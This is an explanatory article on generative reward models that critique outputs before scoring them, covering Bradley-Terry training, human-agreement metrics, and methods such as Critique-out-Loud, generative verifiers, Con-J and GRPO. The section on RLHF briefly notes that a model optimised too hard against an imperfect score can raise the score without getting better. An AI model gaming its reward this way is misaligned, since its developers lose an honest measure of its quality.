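# Reward models that write a critique before scoring, and how well they match human preferences for code and images

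## What a reward model is and how its agreement with people is measured

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's outputs as a stand-in for human judgment. Developers use the scores to train the other model or to pick the best of several outputs. They need this stand-in when people can recognise good work but nobody can write a formula for it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader may well prefer one of them, but there is no correct answer to compare them with.

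A scalar reward model returns only a number, while a generative reward model first writes a critique of the output and then gives a verdict, which can be a score, a winner or a tie. Researchers have to test whether writing the critique brings the verdict closer to what people would choose, and the result depends a good deal on how they measure agreement.

### From human labels to a score

Reward models are trained on comparisons. A labeller sees a request with two outputs and marks the better one, often on a scale. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no middle, which forces a choice. Developers usually reduce the answer to a winner and a loser before training. Companies that make image generators collect similar labels from their customers. Midjourney, for example, shows several pictures for each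 request and uses the customer's pick as data. The preferred output may still be poor, because the labeller only compares it with the others shown.

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, collected more comparisons at a time by having labellers rank four to nine outputs for the same prompt. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them together as independent examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step.

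The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects such labels to scores. It assumes that each output has a hidden positive strength, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. Writing the strengths as e^a and e^b, where a and b are the two scores, gives

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split. If A scores 1 point higher, people are predicted to prefer it 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, 95%. Adding ten points to every score leaves these predictions unchanged, so a score of 4 means little on its own.

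To build a scalar reward model, developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into one number. For each labelled pair the model scores both outputs, and training lowers the loss

loss = −ln P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

Suppose the model scores A one point higher than B, which gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeller chose A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeller chose B. Training raises the score of the labeller's choice relative to the other score. The size of the gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the outcome that didn't happen, which is 0.27 if the labeller chose A and 0.73 if the labeller chose B.

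*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) sets out a standard justification for the Bradley-Terry formula. Each labeller has a private utility for every output and picks the output whose utility is higher after random noise is added. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution, the formula follows exactly. But that derivation concerns one person, while training pools everyone's labels and fits a single score to each output. If three labellers in four always prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln 3, about 1.1. The gap is the same if all four labellers each choose A three times in four. The scores therefore can't distinguish a split in taste from individual indecision, which matters for anything people judge partly by taste.

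### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model in training answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This repeats over a large set of prompts. The InstructGPT researchers did not maximise the score alone. Leaving aside an extra term that preserved the model's general language skills, they maximised

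score − β × ln(p_now / p_before)

where p_now is the probability that the model currently gives to its answer, p_before is the probability under the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second term, known as a KL penalty, holds the model near its starting point, because a model that optimises too hard against an imperfect score can raise the score without getting better.

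Best-of-N sampling is simpler because it changes no weights. The generator produces N answers, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the top one. Reward models that are more accurate on labelled comparisons also seem to do better at this task. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' benchmark scores and their results in best-of-N selection on text tasks that included mathematics and coding.

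### A judge that explains itself first

A judge is any model that evaluates outputs, whether or not it was trained to do so. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested general chatbots as judges, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-4. Their MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions. The judge receives the user's question and two anonymous answers, with instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to be swayed by the answers' order or length or the assistants' names. It must first compare the answers and "provide a short explanation", then print a letter for A, B or a tie in a fixed format that a program can read.

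The explanation comes before the verdict because a language model writes from left to right, and each word depends on the words before it, so the verdict can draw on the explanation. An explanation written after the verdict could only justify a choice already made. Some judges skip the explanation. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, includes a "vanilla" judge that only names the better answer. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, counts both prompted chatbots and specially trained critics as generative reward models. It also describes hybrids with one output for a number and another for a critique. There are several ways to get a usable number from the text.

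The MT-Bench prompt above is an example of pairwise judging, in which the judge sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. In pointwise judging, the judge sees one output and grades it. Zheng and colleagues also have a pointwise prompt, in which the judge gives a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. Scalar reward models learn from pairs but work pointwise, since they score each output separately and the higher score wins.

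Each format has drawbacks. The number of possible pairwise comparisons grows quickly, from 45 for ten outputs to 4,950 for a hundred. Pairwise verdicts can also flip when the two outputs swap places, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the verdicts conflicted. Pointwise grading scales better, but it can miss small differences between two good answers, and the grades may drift with a new judge model.

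### Reading an agreement figure

Agreement is the share of individual comparisons in which the judge's verdict equals the human label. Zheng and colleagues measured it against 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students. These are their results for the first turn of the MT-Bench conversations:

| Who is compared | Ties included (chance 33%) | Ties dropped (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, pairwise, and a person | 66% | 85% |
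| GPT-4, pointwise, and a person | 60% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| A person and the human majority | 81% | 90% |

GPT-4 agrees with people 66% of the time when ties count and 85% of the time when they are excluded. Part of the difference is chance, because random guessing is right a third of the time with three equally likely labels and half the time with two. (In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers picked the best of four texts, so guessing was right 25% of the time.) The rest comes from leaving out the hard cases. The 66% is based on 1,343 votes and the 85% on 859 of them. The other 484, more than a third, were left out because the person, GPT-4 or both had called a tie. The published figures imply that the two agreed on only about a third of those 484. In the same table, pointwise judging matches pairwise judging when ties are excluded but falls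 behind when they count, because two separate grades often come out equal.

Measured agreement also depends on the choice of pairs, and a test set with many unevenly matched pairs will raise it for any judge. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% when the two competing models were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better.

People disagree with each other, so no judge can match all of them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward model predicted the choices of the labellers it was trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labellers it was not trained on with 69.6%. It was therefore nearly as good as another labeller at predicting a new labeller's choices.

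Zheng and colleagues' best-known finding is that GPT-4 agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. Their table supports this, but they point out that the test is easier to pass than it sounds. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, yet a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. The fairer upper bound is how often a person matches the human majority, and GPT-4 falls 5 points short of that when ties are excluded and 15 points short when they are included.

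In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two panels of five professional designers compare graphics from four image generators. A designer sided with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time, which they treat as the level a model should aim for. However, their formula inflates this ceiling by counting the designer's own vote as part of the majority. The panels split three to two on 47% of pairs, four to one on 36%, and agreed unanimously on 17%. These splits imply that two designers picked at random agree on about 58% of pairs, and that a designer matches the majority of the other four about 60% of the time, if a two-two split counts as half. The best of nine off-the-shelf systems reached 54.3%, and a small model trained on the designers' own votes reached 61.1%. The trained model is therefore well below the 74% ceiling but roughly as good as one more designer when compared with the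 60% figure.

None of these figures shows that the labels are right. When labellers on MT-Bench disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's explanation. The labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Either some of the measured disagreement was human error, or the explanations persuaded people regardless of whether they were right, and the experiment does not show which.

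### Kappa and ranking correlation

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-4's 85% agreement without ties becomes 0.70 when chance is one half, and its 66% with ties becomes 0.49 when chance is one third. The gap remains after the correction, which confirms that dropping ties made the task easier as well as raising the baseline.

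The full version of kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label, which matters when one label dominates. If a person and a judge each call 90% of outputs acceptable, they will agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only 0.17.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups of raters. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, cites a dataset of graded videos where the raters' kappa was below 0.1 in one trial, and attributes this to blurry boundaries between neighbouring grades. It contrasts this with yes-or-no checklists, where raters agreed about 89% of the time. The contrast is plausible, but the 89% figure is not corrected for chance, so it can't be compared directly with the kappa.

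Ranking correlation measures how closely the judge's ordering of whole systems matches people's. Kendall's tau is the share of system pairs that the two orderings rank alike minus the share they rank differently, so it runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's rho compares each system's position in the two orderings. The two measures are not interchangeable. With four systems and one neighbouring pair swapped, tau is 0.67 and rho is 0.80.

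A judge can rank systems well while getting many single comparisons wrong. Suppose people prefer system A to system B in 60% of comparisons, and a judge reverses the human verdict at random a quarter of the time. The judge agrees with people 75% of the time and still prefers A in 55% of comparisons, which is enough to order the two systems correctly given a large sample. A large sample averages out random errors but doesn't correct a consistent bias toward one system's style. Random errors that are tolerable in a leaderboard would still hurt best-of-N selection, where a few individual scores determine which output each user gets.

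Researchers also compute these correlations over single outputs. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), which concerns reward models for robots, reports a rho with human ratings of 0.42 for its model's pointwise outputs and 0.55 for its pairwise ones, over 1,000 test cases. The difference gives some support to pairwise judging, but neither correlation measures how well the model would rank competing systems.

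### Why code and images are hard cases

People can judge a chatbot's answer by reading it, but source code does not fully show how a program behaves. The code can read well even though a button does nothing or a game freezes on the second level, and a labeller or judge who sees only the source has to guess whether such faults exist. *BigCodeArena* (2025) collects human preferences on the premise that they are more reliable when people can see the code run. Generated images, video and rendered application screens raise a similar difficulty, because a judge has to see them well enough to notice details such as a misspelled word on a poster.

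Unit tests can establish that a function returns the right value, but whether a page looks inviting is a matter of taste. The designers in Zhu and colleagues' study agreed most about whether the requested text appeared correctly in the image (a mean tau of 0.22, or 61% of pairs) and least about colour harmony (0.10, or 55%). Both figures are low. On the same measure, crowdworkers who compared photo-style images from strong generators reached 0.30, or 65%. A reward model for graphic design therefore has less human consensus to learn from than one for photo-style images, especially on subjective questions such as colour harmony.

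## How a written judgment becomes a score

Reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling need a number for each output, or at least a winner, but a critique is text. Developers can add a layer that turns the critique into a score, feed another model's critiques to a scalar reward model, have the judge write a score as text, or use the probability the judge gives to a word such as "yes". The choice affects how often outputs tie, how much scores vary between runs and how much computing is needed.

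### A critique followed by a scalar head

*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) keeps the reward head, the small scoring layer of a scalar reward model, but adds a written critique before the score. The model reads a request and one output and writes a critique, then the head computes a number from all three. In the paper's illustration, a chatbot suggests ways to improve reward models, the model criticizes the answer for never mentioning critiques, and the head returns 0.379.

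Training takes three steps. A language model first learns to write critiques by imitating those of a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B. It then writes its own critiques of every output in the training set, and these replace the larger model's. Finally, the researchers add the head and train the whole model on

loss = preference loss + λ × critique loss

The preference loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, except that each score also depends on a critique. The critique loss preserves the model's ability to write critiques, and λ sets the weight of this loss.

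The results depend on the second step. In use, the head receives only the model's own critiques. When the researchers trained it on the larger model's critiques instead, accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 labelled pairs, fell by 5.60 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 3.03 points for a 70-billion-parameter one. The full method had beaten ordinary scalar models, which write no critique, by 4.65 and 5.84 points respectively, so the smaller model trained on the larger model's critiques did about a point worse than an ordinary scalar model.

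Critique-out-Loud also picked better answers in best-of-16 selection, raising the win rate by 1.84 and 0.89 points. This is weaker evidence about human preferences, because Llama-3.1-405B labelled the training pairs, wrote the original critiques and judged which answers won.

### Critiques from another model

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024), a chatbot critiques each output individually, and the researchers append the critique to the output. A separate scalar reward model, which writes no text itself, learns to score the combined text. The chatbot is also needed at test time, because the reward model is trained to score outputs with critiques attached.

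How much critiques help depends on which model writes them and which model reads them. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on 5,000 human-labelled pairs got 55% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs right, a category that includes pairs of correct and buggy code. Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised this to 75%, while critiques from the Llama 2 7B chatbot lowered it to 43%. A 35-billion-parameter model that had already been through preference training scored 90% without critiques, and critiques from all six critics lowered its score.

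Ye and colleagues estimate that one preference pair with high-quality critiques is as useful for training a reward model as about 40 pairs without critiques, because 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques gave better results than 200,000 pairs without any. With critiques from Command R+, a weaker model, 5,000 pairs matched about 90,000 pairs without critiques, a ratio of 18, and the advantage had mostly disappeared once both reward models had 200,000 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo also critiques every test output, so the estimate reflects a strong model's help during scoring as well as the reduced need for labels.

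### A score written as text

The simplest method is to have the judge print a score or a winner, as in the MT-Bench prompts. This needs no extra layer in the model, so it works with any chatbot. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek-GRM, a model that reads a request with one or more outputs and writes down the principles it will apply. It then writes a critique and a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each output. Because every output gets its own score, the same model can rate one output, a pair or a longer list.

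Scoring in whole numbers causes ties. When Ye and colleagues asked Command R+ to score outputs from 0 to 10 as a baseline, it gave the better output a higher score in only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs. Random guessing would get 50%, so most of the failures were presumably ties, which their measure counts as errors. Asking for a critique first raised the figure to 37%. Reward models that read Command R+'s critiques and scored the outputs with a trained head reached 70% and 81%, depending on the base model. Those heads had also learned from 5,000 human labels, but the critiques evidently contained distinctions that the written scores lost.

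### The probability of "yes"

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained models to check solutions to mathematics and word-manipulation problems. The model reads a problem and a solution, writes a step-by-step check, and then answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability of the first word:

score = p(Yes | problem, solution, check)

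A judge would print "No" whether it gave "yes" a 1% or a 49% chance, but using that probability as the score preserves the difference. The judge learns through ordinary next-word prediction on checks that end in the right answer.

One test problem involves two streaming services that cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The proposed solution gives a total of $8 instead of $16. A scalar reward model scored this wrong solution 0.999, while the verifier, whose written check accounted for the word "each", scored it 0.0015. On college mathematics questions, selecting the best of 32 solutions got 53.0% right with the scalar model and 56.1% with the verifier. A version that answered "Yes" or "No" without writing a check did about as well as scalar models or slightly better, so most of the improvement came from writing the check rather than from using a probability as the score.

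These problems have definite answers. For a web page or a poster, the question would have to be something like "Would people prefer this?", and success at finding arithmetic errors is weak evidence that a reward model can predict what people prefer.

### Why one critique is a noisy measurement

A judge that samples its words will write a different critique each time, and the score can change with it. One critique of a web page may mention a dead button, and the next may discuss the colours and miss it. The more stable quantity is the average over the critiques the judge might write, which developers estimate from K samples:

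r(x, y) = E[s(x, y, c)] ≈ (1/K) × [s(x, y, c₁) + … + s(x, y, c_K)]

Here x is the request, y is the output and c is a critique. The function s gives the score that follows the critique, whether that score comes from a head, a written number or the probability of "yes".

Suppose a judge critiques and scores two web pages four times each. Page A gets 4, 3, 4, 4 and page B gets 3, 4, 3, 3. A wins on average, 3.75 to 3.25, but B wins 4 to 3 if only the second scores are compared. If these frequencies are typical of the judge, one critique per page would favour A 56% of the time, produce a tie 38% of the time and favour B 6% of the time. With four critiques per page, A would win 89% of the time and B 3%. The spread of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of critiques, so halving it takes four times as many critiques.

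Lambert describes a common trick for reducing this variance by setting the sampling temperature to 0. The judge then always chooses the most probable next word, so it writes the same critique every time. The score stops varying, but it still depends on one of many possible critiques, and that one may have missed the dead button.

The examples in *Generative Verifiers* suggest how much checks of the same solution can vary. Zhang and colleagues averaged 32 checks per solution. One solution with an algebra mistake has an average score of 0.438, even though the check printed in the paper finds the mistake and answers "No". Another solution, which does not convert minutes into hours, averages 0.2498. These averages are almost exactly 14/32 and 8/32, so each check probably ended in near certainty, with 14 checks passing the first wrong solution and 8 passing the second. If so, a single check would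 have been confidently wrong 44% of the time on the first problem and 25% on the second.

### What averaging gains

Liu and colleagues compared several judges with different numbers of sampled critiques. The figures are average scores across a group of reward-model benchmarks:

| Judge | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, written verdicts | 67.0 | 67.6 | – |
| Prompted judge, votes weighted by probability | – | 68.1 | – |
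| Critique-out-Loud | 68.5 | 68.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best half of critiques only | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |

DeepSeek-GRM gets most of the benefit of repeated sampling from the first eight samples. Eight samples score 2.7 points higher than one critique sampled at a nonzero temperature, but only 0.7 points higher than a single critique at temperature 0, which scores 69.9. Part of that 0.7-point gain may come from breaking ties. The researchers add up the scores, so eight scores from 1 to 10 give a total between 8 and 80, and equal totals are rarer than equal single scores.

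Filtering the critiques helped more than sampling more of them. In the last row, a separate scalar model discards the worse half of the critiques. It was trained to predict which critiques lead to correct verdicts. Eight samples with this filter did better than 32 without it.

Critique-out-Loud gained only 0.3 points, because its scores hardly changed even when the critiques changed a lot. Ankner and colleagues had found much the same in their own tests. Averaging up to 16 critiques helped only on reasoning pairs, by at most 0.70 points for the small model and 0.49 for the large one, and did not improve best-of-N selection. On those pairs, the small model gained consistently only on answers of one or two sentences. For longer answers, accuracy got worse beyond eight critiques. Averaging can only remove mistakes that vary between critiques, so it can't correct the score when every critique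 misses the same bug.

### Reading the whole score distribution

Sampling several critiques takes a lot of compute, and even a single critique provides more information than the printed score. Just before printing a score, the judge assigns a probability to every score it could print. Suppose the probabilities for output A are 10% for a 3, 50% for a 4 and 40% for a 5, while those for output B are 40% for a 3, 50% for a 4 and 10% for a 5. The most likely printed score is 4 for both, but the expected scores, which are averages weighted by these probabilities, are 4.3 for A and 3.7 for B.

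*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the expected score with the most probable score for four judges. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When judges graded single outputs from 1 to 9 without a critique, using the expected score raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%, and that of the small Llama-3.1-8B from 72.2% to 79.3%.

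Ties explain nearly all of this improvement. The most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and each tie counted as half correct. On those same pairs, the expected scores picked the right output 72% and 69% of the time. That alone would add about 4 and 7 percentage points, which matches the improvement. When the researchers moved from 9 possible scores to 99, GPT-4o's most probable scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs.

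Expected scores also improve calibration. A judge is well calibrated if, when it favours an output with 70% confidence, people prefer that output 70% of the time. Keeping only the judge's final word loses the difference between a slight preference and a strong one. The researchers measured calibration with the mean squared error between the judge's prediction and the share of people who chose each output, where lower is better. For GPT-4o on MT-Bench, the error fell from 0.145 with the most probable score to 0.097 with the expected score.

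Writing a critique first removes much of the spread this method relies on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench was 0.103 without a critique and 0.039 with one. The judge has already committed to a verdict in its critique before it prints a score, so the uncertainty moves from the score to the choice of critique. This fits the near-certain checks in *Generative Verifiers*. When the researchers used expected scores, judges that skipped the critique did better in 30 of 40 comparisons. However, they tested only one critique per judgment, and averaging over several might recover the lost spread.

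Probabilities also help with pairwise verdicts. Wang and colleagues added up the probabilities from both orders of the two responses before choosing a verdict, instead of calling a tie when the orders gave different winners. The total can still favor one response if the judge favors it strongly in one order and favors the other only weakly in the reverse order. With Llama-3.1-8B and a format that allowed ties, this method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

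Coarse scores can also contradict the same judge's pairwise verdicts. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found such conflicts in 23.32% of pairs when Llama-3.1-70B graded on a five-point scale. Combining a 100-point scale with expected scores cut this to 14.89%. These conflicts include pairs where the two responses got equal scores but one won the pairwise comparison, so some of the reduction comes from having fewer ties.

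No single score range seems to be best. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, tested five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, in 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each range did best at least once. They then pooled the full score distributions of six small judges. The mean rank correlation with human scores was 0.304 with equal weights and 0.383 with weights that varied by example, compared with 0.341 for the best single judge in each test. The advantage of varying weights over the best single judge was too uncertain to be conclusive in the first ten tests. Over 16 tests it was 0.039 and statistically significant, although some of those tests share the same data.

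### The cost in computing

A scalar reward model processes the text once, while a generative one must also write a critique word by word, and write another for every extra sample. Scoring ten outputs with eight critiques each requires 80 critiques, and comparing all 45 pairs in both orders, with eight critiques per comparison, requires 720. *RewardAnything* (2025) argues that repeated reasoning over pairs is too slow for reinforcement learning, and uses a model that scores and ranks all the candidates in one call.

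Judging all the answers together can also be more accurate. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank six MT-Bench answers directly, it got about 86% of the implied pairs right, compared with 83% when it graded the answers one at a time. However, direct ranking was the list method most sensitive to the order in which the answers were presented. Pointwise judging avoids that problem because the judge is given only one output at a time.

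### Why training on pairs can spoil single scores

Most human labels are comparisons, and a judge trained only on comparisons can rank outputs well but grade them badly. A judge that only learned to name a winner has no natural way to rate a single output. Even a judge that prints scores may not learn to use them consistently across requests. *J1* (2025) includes a pointwise judge that scores each output from 0 to 10 and receives a training reward of 1 if the preferred output gets the higher score. As with Bradley-Terry scores, only the comparison counts, so scores of 9 and 8 receive the same reward as scores of 3 and 2. A 7 for one request may therefore describe worse work than a 5 for another. This does no harm in best-of-N selection, where all the outputs answer the same request, but it would make a rule such as "reject anything below 6" unreliable.

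A judge also has less information when it scores one output alone. If it compares two versions of a web page, it can notice that only one has a working menu, but if it sees a single version, it must already know that the page should have a menu. *MENLO* (2025), a study of text quality in 47 languages, gave untrained judges a detailed five-point rubric and either one response or two. Grading two side by side improved the accuracy of the preferences implied by their scores by up to 18.0%, even though the rubric was meant to make comparison unnecessary. *J4R* (2025) notes that people also find comparing easier than grading. According to *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), an off-the-shelf judge applies a pass mark from its general training, which rarely matches the one its user wants and leads to inflated and erratic scores.

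Developers can combine the two kinds of training. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on image and video generation, uses pairwise labels to teach its reward model fine distinctions, then scores outputs one at a time to reduce computation. DeepSeek-GRM's training includes single outputs with known ratings, for which the model receives a reward only if it matches the rating exactly. These ratings give the scale a fixed meaning, which comparisons alone can't provide.

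## How models are trained to write judgments

A preference dataset records which of two outputs a person chose, but rarely the reason. That is enough to train a scalar reward model, because its loss depends only on the winner and the loser. A generative reward model also has to write a critique, and the dataset contains no correct critiques to learn from. People could supply their reasons, but Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* that people often struggle to put a preference into words. Developers therefore have a model write the critiques, then check the verdict each one leads to against the human label.

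### Copying a stronger model

The most direct way to get critiques is to have a stronger model write them, as in the first step of Critique-out-Loud. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) used only 707 examples. It started with 10,000 labelled pairs, kept those that a judge got wrong at least once in three attempts, and removed near-duplicates and doubtful labels. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote a critique for each remaining pair, and smaller models learned to reproduce these critiques word by word. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 68.8% to 76.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 77.4% to 80.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

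Llama-3-8B scored 75.4% after training on 1,000 random pairs from a carefully checked dataset. After training instead on 1,000 random pairs from the Chatbot Arena website, where the votes are noisier, it scored 68.3%, slightly below its score before training.

DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length and then summarises its reasoning in a short explanation. Huang and colleagues kept only the explanation, because they thought a single flaw usually decides a comparison. After reinforcement learning, the Llama model reached 84.1% if it had first imitated the short explanations, 78.7% if it had first imitated the full text, and 80.8% if it had imitated neither.

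Imitation is limited because the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to copy, as Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) observe in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*.

### Keeping the critiques that match the label

Critic-RM learns from critiques written by its own base model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model writes ten critiques of each output, and each critique ends with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers keep a pair of outputs only if the human-preferred output has the higher average score. For example, if a person preferred output A and the critiques give A an average of 7.1 and B an average of 6.4, the researchers keep the pair. If B averages higher, they discard the pair and all twenty critiques.

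This filter works on averages, so a pair that passes can still contain bad critiques. The same model therefore refines the remaining critiques. In one version, it merges the ten critiques of each output into a summary. In the other, it grades each critique and keeps the best two.

Critic-RM then learns to write such critiques and to score outputs with a reward head. Critique writing improves with several examples per output, but reward heads tend to overfit after one pass over the data, so the first pass trains only critique writing. During the second pass, the scoring loss gradually increases to 90% of the total weight. Constant weights and the reverse order both gave worse results.

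The training pairs came from five public datasets with human labels, plus synthetic pairs on mathematics and safety. On RewardBench, Critic-RM scored 89.6% with summaries and 90.5% with ranked critiques. Critique-out-Loud, which Yu and colleagues retrained from the same base model on the same pairs, scored 87.6%. With a tenth of the data, Critic-RM reached about 87.6%.

Leaving out the filter lowered accuracy, most of all on the benchmark's harder chat questions. However, removing the same noisy pairs also improved an ordinary scalar model, which reads no critiques, so some of the benefit comes from cleaner preference data rather than better critiques. The filter also discards useful data, because the pairs it removes are those where the model disagrees with people. Some of these pairs have wrong labels, but others are the ones the model could learn most from.

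### Learning from wrong critiques

Ye and colleagues' method, Con-J, uses wrong critiques as examples of what to avoid. The judge, built on Qwen2-7B-Instruct, compares each pair of outputs eight times. The researchers then match critiques where the judge picked the human-preferred output with critiques where it picked the other one, up to four matches per pair of outputs.

Sometimes all eight critiques pick the same output, which leaves nothing to contrast. The researchers then tell the model which output to prefer and ask for a critique that reaches this conclusion, once for the correct output and once for the wrong one. This guarantees a contrasting pair even when every original critique picks the wrong output, a case in which Critic-RM's filter would drop the example.

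Con-J learns from these contrasts by direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of a good text relative to a bad one without a separate reward model:

loss = −ln σ(η × [ln(p_now(good) / p_before(good)) − ln(p_now(bad) / p_before(bad))])

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), the same function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. p_before is the model's probability for the critique before training, and η sets how strongly changes in probability affect the loss. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If η is 1 and training doubles the probability of the good critique and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to about 0.22.

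The researchers had about 120,000 human-labelled pairs for creative writing and 50,000 each for mathematics and code. They trained a separate judge for each and measured its accuracy on held-out pairs:

| Training | Creative writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Imitating correct critiques only | 54.6% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Contrasting critiques, no hints | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
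| Contrasting critiques, with hints | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

Imitating correct critiques added less than two points anywhere. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because right and wrong critiques share most of their wording. "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" is correct for one pair, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped is correct for another, so a model that imitates both mainly learns the template. When DPO compares a right and a wrong critique of the same pair, the shared wording largely cancels out, leaving the part that decides the verdict.

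Huang and colleagues also found that DPO on right and wrong critiques worked better than imitating correct ones. Llama-3-8B scored 83.2% on RewardBench after DPO, compared with 74.8% after imitating correct critiques of a larger dataset, which was slightly less than after the 707 examples alone. In place of hints, they used a second model, which is given the desired verdict and writes a critique to match. It supplies a wrong critique when the judge was right and a right one when the judge was wrong. Using only the judge's own samples gave 81.2%, so forcing the contrast added 2 points, much less than in Con-J.

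### Reinforcement learning from correct verdicts

DPO trains the judge on critiques it wrote before the update. As the judge changes, it stops making some of the mistakes in those critiques and starts making new ones that they don't contain. Reinforcement learning avoids this by sampling new critiques throughout training. For each labelled pair, the judge writes several critiques, each with a verdict. A program gives each critique a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise, and an update then makes the critiques with above-average rewards more likely.

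Most of these judges use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek researchers developed for mathematical reasoning. It gives critique i the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

where R_i is the critique's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are over all critiques of the same pair. Suppose a person preferred web page B to page A, and the judge writes five critiques, three of which pick B. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Each correct critique gets an advantage of (1 − 0.6) / 0.49 = 0.82, and each wrong one gets −1.22. If only one critique had picked B, its advantage would be 2, and the four wrong ones would get −0.5 each. A rare success therefore has a large effect. If all five verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair, whether it was always right or always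 wrong.

The update then maximises the following quantity, averaged over all words and critiques:

min(g × A, clip(g, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

Here g is the word's new probability divided by its probability when the judge wrote the critique. The clip function limits g to a narrow range. If ε is 0.2, for example, raising the probability of a word in a good critique by more than 20% brings no further gain. The last term is a KL penalty like the one in RLHF, weighted by β.

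Every word in a critique gets the same advantage, so if a critique praises a broken menu but still picks the right page, the false praise is reinforced along with the choice. A critique with no basis picks the right winner half the time. That luck averages out over many pairs, but a bad reason that regularly leads to the right winner, such as length, is reinforced as much as a good one.

Older reinforcement learning methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a second model to predict the reward and use its prediction as the baseline, whereas GRPO uses the group average. Huang and colleagues report that GRPO scored 84.1% on RewardBench with Llama-3-8B, compared with 73.2% for PPO, and 85.3% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 79.8% for PPO. However, the paper's Qwen scores for PPO are identical in every category to its scores for an imitation baseline, which suggests a copying error.

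The main training set had about 9,800 pairs, with eight critiques per pair. Reinforcement learning raised Llama's score from 76.5% after imitation to 84.1%, and Qwen's from 80.0% to 85.3%. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 86.5% before any of this training to 90.5% after it.

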